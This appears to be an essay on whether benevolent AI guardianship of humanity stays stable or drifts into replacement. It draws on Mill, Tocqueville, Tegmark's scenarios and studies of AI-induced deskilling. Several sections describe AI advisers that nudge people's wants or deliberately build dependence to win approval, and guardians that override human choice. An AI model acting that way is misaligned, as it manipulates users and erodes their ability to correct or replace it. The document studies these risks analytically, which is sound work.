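# Whether benevolent guardianship of humanity is stable or drifts into replacement

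## What would count as stable guardianship, and what as replacement?

Benevolent guardianship is an arrangement in which beings wiser and more powerful than humans hold final control over human affairs and use it for people's good. These beings might be AIs or, as in a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, aliens. No such arrangement exists, but some people now seriously propose one. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks helped lead to today's AI, told a conference in August 2025 that developers should give AI something like a mother's instinct. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*).

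Hinton offers parenting and replacement as alternatives, but they could also be early and late stages of the same process. A guardian might mean well and treat people well for centuries, yet still oversee a slow change that ends with no humans left, or with humans who have no say in what happens to them.

People often argue publicly about whether advanced AI would be humanity's protector or its successor. This is one of the themes in *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning. The theme has 20 optimistic chains and 16 pessimistic ones. Six of the optimistic chains hold that superintelligence would help people deal with threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. Among the odder optimistic chains, one has AI-led missions carrying human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule, so that something survives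 even if humanity on Earth ends, and another has AI integrating humanity into something larger. Some listeners would call both of these outcomes protection and others would call them replacement, so at least some of the disagreement is about what the words mean.

### Guardian and ward

A guardian is a being or system that is wiser and more powerful than humans, has final control over their affairs, and wants them to fare well. A ward is whoever lives under that care and control, whether one person or all of humanity. The most important condition is final control. A guardian can leave nearly every decision to its wards and still have final control, as long as its decision stands when they disagree about something it considers important.

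An obedient tool is therefore not a guardian, however clever it is, because whoever gives the orders keeps final control. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) describes an "enslaved god" scenario in which humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce wealth and technology, for good or ill depending on who controls it. A ruler that exploits people is not a guardian either, because it has final control but lacks goodwill.

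An adviser is harder to classify because people can reject its advice. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the score but not to let it determine the sentence. Rost argues that this limit works because a judge can still form an independent view of the defendant. If the program were so far ahead of judges that none of them could form such a view, they would still have the legal right to ignore the score but could not use that right well. An adviser could become a guardian in this way without anyone appointing it.

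Political theorists have long argued about guardianship, mostly with human guardians in mind. Robert Dahl, its best-known modern critic, held that no class of people could have the knowledge and virtue it requires. As Rost notes, a superintelligence might appear to meet the demand for knowledge, which leaves open how much of Dahl's case depended on human shortcomings. A friendlier tradition treats government as a trusteeship. The beneficiary need not have chosen the trustee, but the trustee must act in the beneficiary's interest, and the arrangement must stay revocable. A guardian with final control seems to fail the last condition, because nobody could dismiss it against its will.

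Philip Pettit's theory of freedom is the strictest. For Pettit, people are unfree whenever someone has the *capacity* to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that capacity is never used. A perfectly kind guardian still dominates people who cannot effectively contest it. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made a plainer objection in the same spirit at Hinton's conference. Egan, in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*, reports her saying that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity, and calling for AI that preserves human agency, meaning people's capacity to form their own aims and act on them with real effect.

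Pettit's argument may give good reasons to refuse guardianship from the start, but even someone who accepts all of it can still ask what would happen after a thousand years of guardianship.

### Three kinds of replacement

Replacement means that humanity is no longer a distinct party to its own future. This can happen if humanity goes extinct, loses its role, or changes into something else.

Extinction is the simplest outcome to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves the word for the case where no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a disaster that killed billions would not count. The paper stresses how much an extinction argument has to prove, since people live in scattered places and adapt. Extinction could also happen gradually, if a well-cared-for population had fewer children in each generation until the last person died in comfort.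 An argument for this kind of extinction doesn't have to show that a catastrophe would reach everyone. But it does have to explain why a guardian that wants people to fare well would let the decline continue, since it would presumably notice the population shrinking.

Even this case can be classified in more than one way. Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes on human extinction, distinguishes in Salon (2023) between terminal extinction, in which the species dies out for good, and final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. The guardians would outlive the old man, so anyone who counts them as humanity's successors would call his death a terminal extinction but not a final one.

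Loss of role leaves people alive, perhaps in great numbers. For example, a parliament could still meet, debate and vote, and a guardian could honour every vote, but the votes would concern flags and festivals while the guardian settled energy, law, research and the size of the population. Sienicki and Sienicki call the extreme form permanent human disempowerment and note that it is compatible with material prosperity. They don't count handing decisions over as disempowerment so long as people keep a realistic way of taking them back. The loss of paid work would not be enough by itself either, because a society could leave all its labour to machines and still make its own laws.

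Whether a guardian that holds final control from the start has already replaced humanity in this sense depends on what counts as a realistic way back. If the guardian would return the courts to people who asked for them, and people could still run them, then there is a way back, although it requires the guardian's consent. (A follower of Pettit would say that needing permission means there is no way back.) Humanity has lost its role for good once the guardian would no longer hand anything over, or once people could no longer manage what it handed them.

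The most disputed kind of replacement is humanity changing into something else. Parents might each alter their children a little, or people might copy their minds from brains to computers, until the descendants keep their ancestors' records but share almost nothing else with them. These descendants might be numerous, powerful and happy. Whether humanity has survived depends on how "humanity" is defined, and Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, shows that definitions differ widely. Nick Bostrom uses the word for Earth-originating intelligent life, which includes minds running on computers. Toby Ord would extend it to any new kind of moral agent that people create. Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so on her view humanity has ended if only uploaded minds remain, however well they live. Torres uses the term "normative extinction" for the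 case where humanity leaves successors who lack some attribute or capacity.

The kinds of replacement can blend into each other. Finneron-Burns considers people who grow so dependent on technology that they lose their intelligence, and she writes of cases like this, "Humans continue, but humanity does not." Such people would first lose their role and then become something else, and neither change would have a clear date.

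### What "stable" means

An arrangement is stable when something corrects departures from it so that they do not build up. Drift is uncorrected movement towards replacement through many small steps, none of which is intended to bring it about.

Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose people start out making all the important decisions, and each generation hands over 2 per cent of those it still makes. After 35 generations, somewhat under a thousand years, people make about half of the important decisions. After a hundred generations they make about 13 per cent. Now suppose each generation then also wins back a fifth of the decisions people no longer make. The human share settles near 93 per cent. Even if each generation gave up 10 per cent, the same rate of recovery would keep the share above 70 per cent. How fast people give up decisions therefore matters less than whether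 they regain any.

Stability in this sense allows a good deal of change. Imagine an island of a thousand people whose guardian keeps the peace and maintains the sea walls, and leaves the rest to an elected council. A century later all thousand are dead, and their great-grandchildren speak differently, have dropped the old religion and have repealed most of the old laws. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts as long as new trees replace the ones that die, and the island's people have lasted in the same way. The guardianship has also been stable, because the council still decides what it used to decide and regains any power it lets lapse through neglect.

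On a neighbouring island, life is just as pleasant, but once a decade the council hands one more matter to the guardian and never takes any back. For the first sixty years, a visitor who asked people how they were doing could not have told the two islands apart. The neighbours are flourishing even though their arrangement is failing, so the contentment of wards, even over several generations, is weak evidence that a guardianship is stable.

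Guardianship needs some way to correct the guardian. Rost's historical example is the Roman dictatorship, under which the Senate could give one man full authority in an emergency, for six months at most and only to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost argues that the institution worked because a dictator was not much more capable than the people around him, lived among men who expected him to step down, and would have suffered for staying on. Where such conditions weaken, emergency powers tend to last longer than the emergency, as they did over the twentieth century. These conditions all depend on other people being able to watch the ruler, judge him and punish him. A ruler far beyond everyone else's understanding would undermine them all at once. Wards could not keep such a guardian in check as the Romans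 did Cincinnatus, so most of the correction would have to come from the guardians themselves or from limits that people had set beforehand.

A correcting force can also weaken without anyone removing it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) analyses AI lineages that depend on humans to restore them after failures. If humans prefer to restore the AIs that treat them well, those lineages are more likely to survive failures, and the population stays friendly. This effect weakens as AIs learn to restore themselves, or as they become so numerous that each can expect little human help. In the worst case, AI numbers keep growing while human numbers fall.

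Any claim of stability also needs a time span. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that avoiding extinction for a stated period is different from avoiding it for good, and the same goes for the other kinds of replacement. A stable arrangement isn't necessarily a good one, since a well-run prison could be stable.

### Guardianship among the published scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible outcomes of advanced AI in his book *Life 3.0*, and Conn's summary gives each a sentence or so. Four of them bear on guardianship:

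- **Protector god:** a nearly all-powerful AI intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of being in charge, and hides so well that many doubt it exists.
- **Benevolent dictator:** everybody knows that an AI runs society under strict rules, and most people think this a good thing.
- **Zookeeper:** an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like animals in a zoo and lament their fate.
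- **Descendants:** AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit, so that people regard the machines as worthy children.

The benevolent dictator scenario is the clearest case of guardianship. The protector god is also guardianship, but it is harder to classify because the AI preserves people's *feeling* of control, so they could lose their whole role and never find out. In the zoo scenario, humans survive but lose their role. Whatever care the keeper provides, it is hard to say that it wants them to fare well in any sense they would recognise. In the descendants scenario, humans go extinct and approve of their extinction.

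Tegmark's scenarios are separate outcomes, and drift is movement from one to another. A benevolent dictatorship might turn into a zoo, or end in humanity's graceful exit, without any single step that a reasonable person at the time would have called a betrayal.

### Four routes of drift

One way guardianship can drift into replacement is through the loss of human skill and self-rule. People stop doing what the guardian does better, lose the ability to do it, and eventually can't take back what they handed over. This leads most directly to loss of role.

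People might instead keep their abilities but lose their reasons for using them. If a guardian can cure every disease and prove every theorem before people do, much of what has given human lives purpose may disappear. A humanity without purposes of its own might let its role lapse or not bother to continue existing.

The guardians themselves may change. They could revise their values over thousands of years, or build successors whose goodwill is a slightly worse copy of their own. Either change could lead to any of the three kinds of replacement, because humanity would lose the guardians that would otherwise have prevented them.

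Lastly, the humans may change. People might ask a kind guardian for enhancement, which raises bodies or minds beyond the ordinary human range, or for uploading, which moves or copies minds to computers, and the guardian might agree. After enough of these changes, there may be nobody left of the kind the guardian set out to protect.

All four routes start from guardians who sincerely wish people well, an assumption that much writing on AI risk does not make. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which expects a superintelligence that escaped human control to be incompatible with human life. If that school is right, there will be no guardianship to assess. But assuming goodwill does not make the problem trivial. Rost makes a similar assumption, that the superintelligence at least tries to fulfil its mandate, and still finds structural failures in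 four of the six requirements he sets for legitimate government.

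## Why might good care weaken the people who receive it?

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill attacked a common saying of his time, that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. Mill argued that even if the despot were wise, virtuous and competent, his rule would still harm people's minds and characters.

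### A perfect ruler and a passive people

Mill first pointed out that he was granting a lot by supposing a despot could govern a whole country well. The despot would have to know in detail what was happening in every district and every office, and a king has only twenty-four hours in his day. This is a serious practical objection for a human ruler, but an AI that could run many copies of itself might overcome it. Guardianship could then come close to the case that Mill allowed only for the sake of argument, in which one superhuman mind manages all the affairs of a people.

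From there his argument has four steps:

1. Faculties grow through use, and nearly everyone needs a practical reason to use them. Only a few people in each generation will think hard about a question when their conclusions can't affect anything.
2. Under an absolute ruler, nobody else's conclusions about public matters have any force. People can at most make suggestions, and the ruler will probably hear only the suggestions of those who already have a reputation.
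3. Most people therefore stop informing themselves about public matters. What they do know is like the knowledge of a craft that someone has who never picked up a tool.
4. They also stop caring. "The food of feeling is action," Mill wrote, and he thought that people with nothing to do for their country would not care about it.

None of these steps requires the ruler to make a mistake or want anything bad. Mill even thought that in a civilised country a good despot did more harm than a bad one, because mild rule weakens people's will to resist. He argued that nearly two generations under Augustus left Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius, a far worse ruler.

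Mill's historical evidence is weaker than his reasoning. Later in the same chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* (Project Gutenberg), he compares the Greek cities with the Persian provinces, and Switzerland, Holland and England with Austria, to show that free peoples prosper more. But these places differed in much besides their form of government. He also relies on crude generalisations about "Oriental" peoples. And he expected a stronger nation to conquer a passive one, but a powerful guardian would prevent that, so the passivity could continue.

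Mill thought some ability would survive under a benevolent despot, because families would still have to run their own lives, a few scholars would pursue science, and the despot would need trained officials. But a human despot leaves these tasks to others largely because he can't do everything himself, and a more capable guardian might take over all of them.

Two decades before Mill, the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville predicted in *Democracy in America* that democratic nations would come under guardians rather than tyrants. He imagined a power that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would keep people safe, supply their needs, arrange their pleasures and manage their main concerns, until they had little reason to think for themselves.

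Mill worried most about people losing their part in public affairs, but Tocqueville thought control over small things was more dangerous. Obedience demanded only on rare, important occasions burdens few people, while petty control affects everybody every day. No single instance is worth fighting over, so people give way each time and gradually stop exercising their will. Tocqueville didn't expect elections to protect them, because people who no longer run their own affairs will choose their leaders badly. On his account, letting wards vote every few years on whether to keep their guardian would be a weak safeguard.

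The tutelary power Tocqueville describes aims to keep people in childhood, so it is not fully benevolent. He wrote that it would resemble a parent's authority if it aimed to prepare them for adulthood. If Mill is right, even a guardian that sincerely wants people to grow up could stop them from doing so by governing too well.

### Care that forbids every risk

Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (*Astounding Science-Fiction*, 1947) takes the idea of flawless care to an extreme. Its robots, called humanoids, have the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". One of them tells Underhill, who sells an older and clumsier make of robot, that they have ended human unhappiness on many other planets. The humanoids offer a free first trial. Their brochure shows a woman bent over a stove, hammering at a typewriter and toiling at a factory machine. Beside each picture, another shows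 her relaxing, sunbathing or dancing while a humanoid does the work.

The help later becomes compulsory. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a review of a volume that includes the story, says the robots forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new. Tangent Online's *Dimension X*, a review of a radio version, says they take away choice wherever they judge it to be against people's interests and lobotomise anyone who resists. Early in the story, Underhill whistles as he mends a screen door with a hammer and nails, and as a boy he dreamed of building nuclear power plants. A ban on everything dangerous would stop him from doing either.

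Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* notes that the motto makes the same basic points as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm, and it overrides the law that requires obedience. It makes no exception for small risks, so a robot that applied it strictly would take Underhill's hammer away even if he ordered it not to.

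A story can't show how likely such an outcome is. The humanoids' goodwill is also plainly defective, because they try to prevent harm but give no weight to people's wish to run their own lives. A guardian with a fuller idea of a good life would not forbid people to use hammers. But it might still do everything in the brochure because people asked it to, and they could become as passive as Mill feared without being forced.

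### How small influences add up

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) give this worry a mathematical form in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. They start from a common standard for safe AI, that a system should do what people would judge to match their intentions. They object that this standard treats intentions as fixed, when people form them partly in response to the choices and advice they get. An AI that aims to satisfy people can meet the wants they have, or it can shift them towards simpler wants that are easier to meet. Mitelut and colleagues expect capable systems to shift people's wants, even without aiming to gain power, because this takes less work. People may not notice, since they can still feel in control after losing it.

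In their simplest simulation, a person chooses at random among four actions while an AI tries to work out which is best. One action gives a reward of 1 every time. The others give 4 a quarter of the time, 10 a tenth of the time and 100 once in a hundred times, so all four average 1. The AI uses temporal-difference learning, which here means moving its estimate for an action a tenth of the way towards each reward it observes from that action. Over ten runs of 10,000 choices, the four actions had the highest estimate 23, 28, 31 and 18 per cent of the time.

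No action was best, but at any moment the AI would still have recommended one because luck skewed its estimates. For example, a single win on the hundred-to-one action raises the AI's estimate for that action from near zero to about 10, and it takes roughly 22 more tries without a win to bring the estimate back down to 1.

Next, Mitelut and colleagues remove the AI and let the value of each action to the person drift at random, to represent the influence of the wider world. The person keeps choosing all four actions about equally often. Then they add an AI that recommends whichever action it estimates to be best and slightly raises that action's value. This increase is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but over time the person ends up choosing only one action.

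Even such a weak nudge can matter if it always points the same way. If 10,000 random pushes each have size 1, they mostly cancel and typically leave a net push of about 100. Over the same number of steps, nudges of 1/200 in one direction add up to 50. The total nudge therefore grows from 1/200 of the net random push to about half of it, and that ratio would keep rising with more steps.

The person also collects more reward with the AI than without it, so anyone who judged the AI by how well it satisfied people would call it a success. Nothing in the simulation makes variety valuable, so whether the person has lost anything depends on whether options matter apart from the rewards they bring. Because the researchers put the nudge in by hand, the simulation shows what a steady influence would do if it existed, not how strongly real systems influence people. The narrowing was weaker but still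 happened when the AI could see only the person's starting values. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift any value did more to preserve the options, a result the researchers call trivial.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only talk and studies how much of people's behaviour follows its advice while their goals stay fixed. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, finds them usually right and stops checking. A year later, this person still wants to go to the same places but couldn't work out the routes alone.

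If reliance is the share of behaviour that follows the advice, it changes each round like this:

new reliance = (1 − δ) × old reliance + η × (1 − old reliance)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If both stay constant, reliance settles at η / (η + δ).

Oberman measures people's power by the outcome they can guarantee for themselves whatever an adviser says. If the adviser can recommend anything they might have done anyway, relying more on the adviser can lower this guarantee but never raise it. Like Pettit's theory of freedom, the measure counts an adviser's capacity to mislead people even if the adviser never uses it.

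The adviser's reward is the user's approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more dependent. Dependent users approve more readily, so the less helpful answer loses some approval now but gains more in later rounds. Whether the adviser comes out ahead depends on how much it values those later rounds. In Oberman's example, such an answer loses 0.1 units of approval and closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap to full reliance, while full reliance would add 1 unit of approval per round. The adviser comes out ahead if it values each round at more than about 91 per cent of the one before.

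At 95 per cent, and with no fading, Oberman's formulas imply that the adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the user followed it about 47 per cent of the time, and then simply answer. At 99 per cent, it would keep building reliance until the user followed it about 90 per cent of the time. Short sessions can remove the incentive to build reliance. If the user's reliance returns to zero after every session, the 95-per-cent adviser never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16.

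Checking the adviser only once, at launch, achieves nothing. No single message can change people's behaviour by more than their current reliance on the adviser allows, but the messages then increase that reliance. A permanent cap on reliance would limit how much of their guarantee people lose. Neither a cap nor short sessions would undo the effects of advice people had already followed.

Part of Oberman's model of an adviser that seeks approval also applies to a benevolent guardian. The model calculates a person's total loss as the value already steered away, plus the guarantee they have lost, minus a credit for real help. A kind guardian could help its wards so much that they gained overall, even while relying on it completely. They would be well off while it stayed kind, but would have nothing to fall back on if it changed.

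The model also assumes that a plainly helpful answer does nothing to build reliance. This fits badly with the driving example, where the person stopped checking because the directions were good. Suppose instead that each good answer closed 1 per cent of the gap to full reliance, and that reliance faded by 0.2 per cent a round. Reliance would settle at about 83 per cent even if no one tried to encourage it. Oberman also leaves out the decay of people's own abilities through disuse, but notes that it would happen even if the adviser had no incentive to cause it, and that neither safeguard would stop it. Mill was describing this decay, and its size has to be measured.

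### Guidance that makes itself unnecessary

Care doesn't always weaken people, and Mill never said that it did. Parents decide almost everything for a small child, and teachers tell their pupils what to work on, yet both usually leave the young more capable. In the chapter before his attack on the good despot, Mill describes a "government of leading-strings", named after the straps that held up children learning to walk. Its ruler has force but seldom uses it, supervises society in a general way, and leaves people to do much for themselves. Mill accepted this only as a means of training people to walk alone, and he had in mind peoples he ranked as less civilised than his own. He also warned that help suited to one stage can unfit people for the next. He thought paternal rule had brought ancient Egypt and China to a certain level of civilisation and then stopped them there, because it had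 left them no mental liberty.

Mill's rulers leave people things to do because nobody can regulate every detail of life. Parents and teachers have limits too. Parents get tired, go out to work and grow old, and a teacher has thirty pupils and a course that ends. Children get much of their practice at managing alone from times when help happens to be unavailable. A guardian without such limits would have to hold back help on purpose.

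Children also catch up with their parents. At some point a daughter can make decisions about her own life about as well as her mother would, and her mother can step back without the decisions getting worse. If guardians stay far wiser than the people in their care, those people never catch up, and letting them decide will always mean accepting some worse decisions.

Mill considered a despot who did step back. Such a ruler might allow a free press, let towns run themselves and consult an elected council, while keeping the last word on law and taxes. People's abilities would grow, and sooner or later most of them would oppose him on something. He could give way and become a constitutional king, or he would have to crush the opposition or face a lasting conflict that Mill was sure the despot would lose. Mill thought educating the people would lead to the same result, noting that Jesuits had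 taught the leaders of eighteenth-century French philosophy, who came to want freedom.

A good despot, then, either weakens his people or prepares them to take over from him. If they took over, guardianship would end with humanity back in charge of its own future rather than replaced. Mill was confident that the despot would lose, but that depends on the people being strong enough to win. Wards could not overpower a guardian far stronger than they were, however well it had educated them. Even if they became capable, united and dissatisfied, they would get their way only if the guardian let them.

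### Is foresight enough?

A wise guardian would know all this and could plan for it. For example, it could avoid judging each request for help separately. Suppose that each time it drafts a ruling for a court, it saves a judge a day's work and reduces the judges' remaining ability by one part in ten thousand. Each request looks worth granting, but after 10,000 of them the judges have about 37 per cent of their original ability. A careful guardian would keep a running total, so it would foresee this loss and could ration its help.

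A guardian also needs information to exercise foresight, and some of it has to come from the wards. Mill believed that the British Parliament of his day sincerely wanted to help working people, but he doubted that its members ever considered questions such as strikes from a worker's point of view. A superhuman guardian might understand its wards much better, but if they had stopped forming views about how they should live, it would have less to learn from them.

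Even with perfect information, the guardian would face a harder problem, because each refusal to help harms someone. Suppose it loses one surgical patient in a thousand, and the best human surgeons lose twenty. To keep human surgery going, it must let people perform real operations, and nineteen more patients in every thousand will die. Those patients are identifiable people who asked for help. The people who benefit live generations later, and mainly if the guardian fails or humanity wants to take medicine back. A guardian that trusted its own future goodwill would see little reason to accept those deaths.

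The wards would not solve this by choosing individually either. Parents may want their society to keep good surgeons and still want the guardian to operate on their own child, since one operation makes almost no difference to the profession. The wards would need a common rule, and they would have to agree on it while they could still run things themselves. If the guardian imposed the rule for the good of their character, it would act much like Tocqueville's tutelary power.

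The guardian could help people keep their skills with fewer deaths by offering practice without stakes, such as simulated operations. Mill probably exaggerated how much people need practical results to make an effort, since plenty of them work hard at chess or dead languages. A few thousand enthusiasts with good simulators might be enough to preserve surgery. Self-government is harder to preserve this way because it needs most of the population to take part, and if Mill is right about most people, they will make the effort only when their decisions count.

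## What does the evidence show about skill and dependence?

If Mill was right, people who rely on a capable machine should do worse when they have to manage without it. Nobody can test this under a guardian, because none exists, but researchers have tested it with doctors, programmers, school pupils and paid participants doing fractions. The relevant measure is how people perform once the machine is gone. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), which deals with AI in cancer diagnosis, separates this from performance with the machine's help. Assisted performance also depends on the machine's abilities, so a clinic's results could improve every year while its doctors became less skilled.

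### Doctors who go back to working alone

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to inspect the bowel for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Newer systems analyse the video as the doctor works and put a box around anything that looks like a growth.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Doctors still did some colonoscopies without it, so the researchers could compare their unaided work in the three months before and after the change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 unaided procedures before the change and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a relative drop of about a fifth.

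Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, found the drop surprising and suspected that over-reliance on the AI explained part of it. But other factors could also explain it, because doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI and the mix of patients may have changed. *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, by Reiss, reports that the study ran from September to March, so the season changed too. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers as concluding only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unaided detection. The review found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way.

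A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 31.9 per cent of procedures at first, 39.5 per cent with AI and 36.3 per cent once AI was withdrawn. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the first and last rates were about the same. The six experienced doctors' rates were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent.

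These studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients when they treated others without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the Polish decline may have reflected a temporary habit. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less while a detection system was on. A doctor used to waiting for the system's detection box might start searching properly again once the system is gone for good. The experienced Norwegians also did not measurably benefit from the AI, which suggests that they never relied on it much.

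The Norwegian figures are too imprecise to rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends to a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish drop. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Projecting the Polish drop into the future would be a mistake, however. If detection fell by a fifth every three months, less than a tenth would remain after three years. But a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, described by Pedersen and colleagues, found no decline in unaided detection after the AI arrived, though the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a small one.

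### Learning with the answers at hand

The experienced doctors had learned the skill before they used the machine. Someone who has the machine from the start may never acquire the skill, and researchers can study this more rigorously because they can randomly assign who gets help.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments of this kind with 1,222 people in the United States. Everyone worked through a series of problems, and about half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which would give the right answer on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The table shows how people did on those three.

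| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out people who couldn't solve at least three of the practice problems, but weak participants who had the AI could pass this test by copying. The researchers excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. In the second version, they screened people before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in problems skipped was small enough to be due to chance.

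How people used the AI seems to have mattered a lot. In the second version, 61 per cent of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well beforehand.

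Fifteen minutes is too short for an adult to forget how to subtract fractions. The AI group had missed some practice that the others got, and may also have lost patience. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have seen problems solved in seconds, solving one by hand feels like more work. A more mundane explanation is that participants were paid the same whatever they answered, and didn't feel like continuing once the AI was taken away. Because the test came immediately afterward, the experiments don't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

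*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied how using AI affects learning a skill needed at work. According to Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, 52 mostly junior programmers wrote code using Trio, a software library that was new to them. Some had an AI assistant that could write all of the code. On a quiz soon afterwards, they averaged 50 per cent, while those who had worked without the assistant averaged 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors. The AI users finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

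Twelve of the programmers who had AI left most of the writing or debugging to it and averaged under 40 per cent on the quiz. Another twelve asked it to explain things, and each of their subgroups averaged 65 per cent or more. The best scores, averaging 86 per cent, came from people who let the AI write the code and then asked it about the result, but there were only two of them, and nobody had assigned them to work that way.

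Weak understanding can stay hidden until something breaks. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), researchers planted a fault in programs that novices had built, but the programs still appeared to work under good conditions. Novices who had used AI without restriction concentrated on visible parts such as buttons, but the fault was in how the program fetched its data. They had never needed to look at that code because the AI's version had worked the first time.

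School pupils show a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues report that Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students GPT-4 while they practised maths, and that they later did worse without it. A tutoring version that helped them work through problems reduced the harm.

Tutoring can only help people who use it, though, and many prefer a quick answer. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse at the end. A benevolent guardian would presumably make its help free, so people might ask for it often.

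### People who learn from machines

Capable machines can also improve people's skills. Shin and colleagues (2023) found that Go players' decisions improved after superhuman programs appeared. Players can study a program's moves at home but have to find their own in a tournament, so they have a reason to understand what the program does.

There are similar signs in medicine. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI detection later performed better colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

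*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) argues that AI holds learners back when it replaces practice but may speed up learning when it complements practice. The study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among those linked to the rosters of two elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of these contests, those who had shifted most towards AI use did better at programming without it.

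Elite contests test unaided skill, so they may select people who practise with AI and exclude those who let it do the work, rather than teach people to use AI well. If the same thing happened under a guardian, a few people would become better than any human has been, and most would fall behind, which would be a bigger problem for self-government than for surgery.

Teachers can also get students to practise checking a machine by making it unreliable. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a course activity in which students worked with deliberately faulty AI code. They reported practising reading, tracing and repairing programs that looked plausible. These are only self-reports, but the method is interesting because it trains people to doubt the machine. A guardian could also plant errors, as long as the errors were harmless and the wards knew to expect some.

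### Handing over judgement

People can keep all their skills and still stop making their own decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week of December 2025 for signs of this.

On their definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that any of these things is true:

- the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
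- the person's value judgements are not authentically their own;
- the person's actions don't fit their values.

For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could persuade them that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into ranking economic needs above the trees. Or they might care about the forest and have the facts right, but submit a comment drafted by the AI that doesn't express what they think. In that last case they have lost no ability, because they could have written a better comment themselves.

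Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A small AI model discarded conversations where disempowerment was barely relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, though this is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale.

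Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might severely distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Usually the AI had agreed too readily with what the user already believed, rather than inventing something. Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked the AI for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them, and came back for the next one.

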